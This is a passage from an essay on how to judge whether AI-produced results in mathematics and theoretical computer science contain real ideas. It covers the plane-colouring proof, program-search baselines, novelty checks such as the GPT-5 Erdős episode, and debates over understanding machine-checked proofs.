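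Citations alone are weak evidence of transfer, because a paper may cite another only as background. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) and *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) both cite OpenAI's ETH paper. Stronger evidence would be a step in either proof that depends on the ETH paper's method.

### Colouring the plane

Suppose every point of the plane must be coloured so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. For nearly 70 years, mathematicians knew only that this takes between four and seven colours. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey raised the lower limit to five with a 1,581-point graph that needs at least five colours, and others later reduced the graph to 509 points. The natural next step was to search for a graph that needs six.

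OpenAI proved in 2026 that the plane needs at least six colours. William Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, writes that he first assumed the company had run a clever search for a larger graph. Instead, the proof shows that if a valid colouring with five colours exists, then one also exists that is "measurable" in a certain weak sense, and then shows that no such measurable colouring exists. In an ordinary measurable colouring, roughly speaking, each colour covers a region with a well-defined area, so mathematicians can use tools that don't apply to arbitrary colourings.

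Kenneth Falconer had already shown that measurable colourings need at least five colours. According to Gasarch, the new part is the use of the weak version to reach a conclusion about all colourings. This makes a good case for a real idea, since the argument can be described briefly and replaces a search that had stalled. There is less evidence than for ETH, however, because Gasarch mentions no simpler proof and no use of the method on other problems. The Lean version of the proof shows only that the theorem is true.

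### Where the gains in program search come from

When evolutionary program search produces a better heuristic, the improvement may come from the model's ideas, the number of attempts, or the framework that people built around the search. FunSearch's best-known result involved all three. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) reports that FunSearch raised the record for a combinatorial problem in eight dimensions from 496 points to 512. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512, and the model wrote only the priority function within the framework. But the researchers also noticed an unexpected symmetry in one of the evolved programs for a related problem. They got better results when they used it to narrow later searches, so at least that program contained something reusable.

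One way to measure how much the search itself contributes is to give the same model the same number of attempts without showing it any earlier programs. *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison across four search methods, four design problems and nine models, with five runs each. Independent attempts generally did not match the search methods. However, a simple search that keeps one program and tries to improve it was often competitive, so the more elaborate features of the other methods accounted for less of the improvement.

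*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) found that two simple baselines matched or beat much more sophisticated methods on mathematical bounds, agent design and machine-learning contests. For the mathematical bounds, results depended mainly on how people defined the space of possible programs and what expert knowledge they put in the prompt, so in such cases much of the insight comes from the person who writes the starting program.

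Verma and colleagues mention a similar finding from another agent system, where plain sampling did better than the full system at finding patterns in DNA. They also cite two studies of research proposals. Reviewers in the first study rated language models' ideas as more novel than human experts' ideas, but the models' advantage shrank in the second, when experts carried out the projects. A novel-sounding description is therefore poor evidence of a useful idea.

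An experiment from the SailSearch project shows how much a real idea can help. The team built nine graphs for the independent set problem by disguising systems of equations about whether sums are odd or even. General-purpose solvers made 154 runs of eight hours each and never found an optimum. A program that recognises the hidden equations and solves them by ordinary elimination found an optimum for every graph in under 0.08 seconds. As expected, that program works only on graphs built this way, because it relies on the hidden equations.

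### Checking whether a result is new

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, objected that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. Weil deleted his post. The search was useful because the papers were hard to find, but it produced no new mathematics.

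A novelty search has to look for the content of a result, since different fields use different names for the same thing. While working on Knuth's problem, Claude called one of its constructions a "3D serpentine pattern". Knuth recognised it as the modular m-ary Gray code, a classical sequence described in one of his own books. A search for "serpentine" would probably have missed it. Aquino-Michaels later found a relevant paper that Knuth had overlooked, though that paper did not solve the problem.

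People also rediscover known results. After the refutation of ETH, several researchers proposed a weaker replacement called "Weak ETH", and one called it "Almost-ETH". Brunner and colleagues then proved it equivalent to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. Earlier authors had also used "Weak ETH" for two other conjectures. A careful search therefore involves restating the result in several equivalent forms, looking in neighbouring fields, following citations backwards and forwards from the closest papers, and asking specialists. Models can help with all of these except asking specialists. A search that finds nothing still doesn't prove that a result is new.

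A paper's description of earlier work is also worth checking. Gasarch noticed that OpenAI's paper on van der Waerden numbers, which concern evenly spaced numbers of the same colour, gives the previous best lower bound as a constant times r^k, when it was a constant times r^(k−1). This error makes the earlier result look stronger, so it doesn't exaggerate the advance. But checking the proof in Lean would not have revealed the error, because a formal proof of the new bound doesn't depend on the old one.

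Even a new statement may follow easily from old work. Majdoddin observed that either refutation of ETH also refutes the Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis, through a reduction known since 2001. Neither company had mentioned this consequence. Pointing it out was useful, but the new insight was in the refutations.

### Whether people need to understand a result

In *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, Aaronson accepts a recent AI proof of one of his own conjectures, although he has not yet understood it, because it has a Lean certificate and human experts have gone through it. There is a good case for accepting a machine-checked result even without expert review, since its truth does not depend on who understands it and other proofs can use it at once. Users of SAT solvers already rely on proofs of many gigabytes that nobody will ever read. If a certificate shows that a factory's schedule is optimal,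 the factory gains nothing by waiting for someone to understand the proof.

The opposite view is that research should explain results as well as establish them. Gasarch hopes that OpenAI's proof of a famous conjecture about evenly spaced numbers, which already has a Lean version, "soon becomes people-understood". People can work on the explanation after a model has found the main idea. In *Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis for the AND Code is False*, Jin (2026) credits ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with the core of a counterexample and describes verifying the proof and reorganising it to make it clearer.

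STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027 that put some weight on understanding. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but every submission now needs a video in which an author explains the work. This makes it harder to submit a paper that none of its authors has read. The video is weaker evidence that the paper contains a real idea, because an author can explain a routine result very well, and a good speaker can rehearse an explanation that a model wrote.

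The Turing machine result shows with unusual precision how much understanding an algorithm can add. Strassle and Subercaseaux show that the main theorem about 3-SAT, with the algorithm treated as a black box, is enough to simulate t steps in time 2^(O(t log log t/√log t)), which proves Lipton's conjecture. By studying the algorithms in the two papers, they found that these also solve a more general problem, in which each condition can be a whole circuit. They used this to remove the factor of log log t from the exponent.
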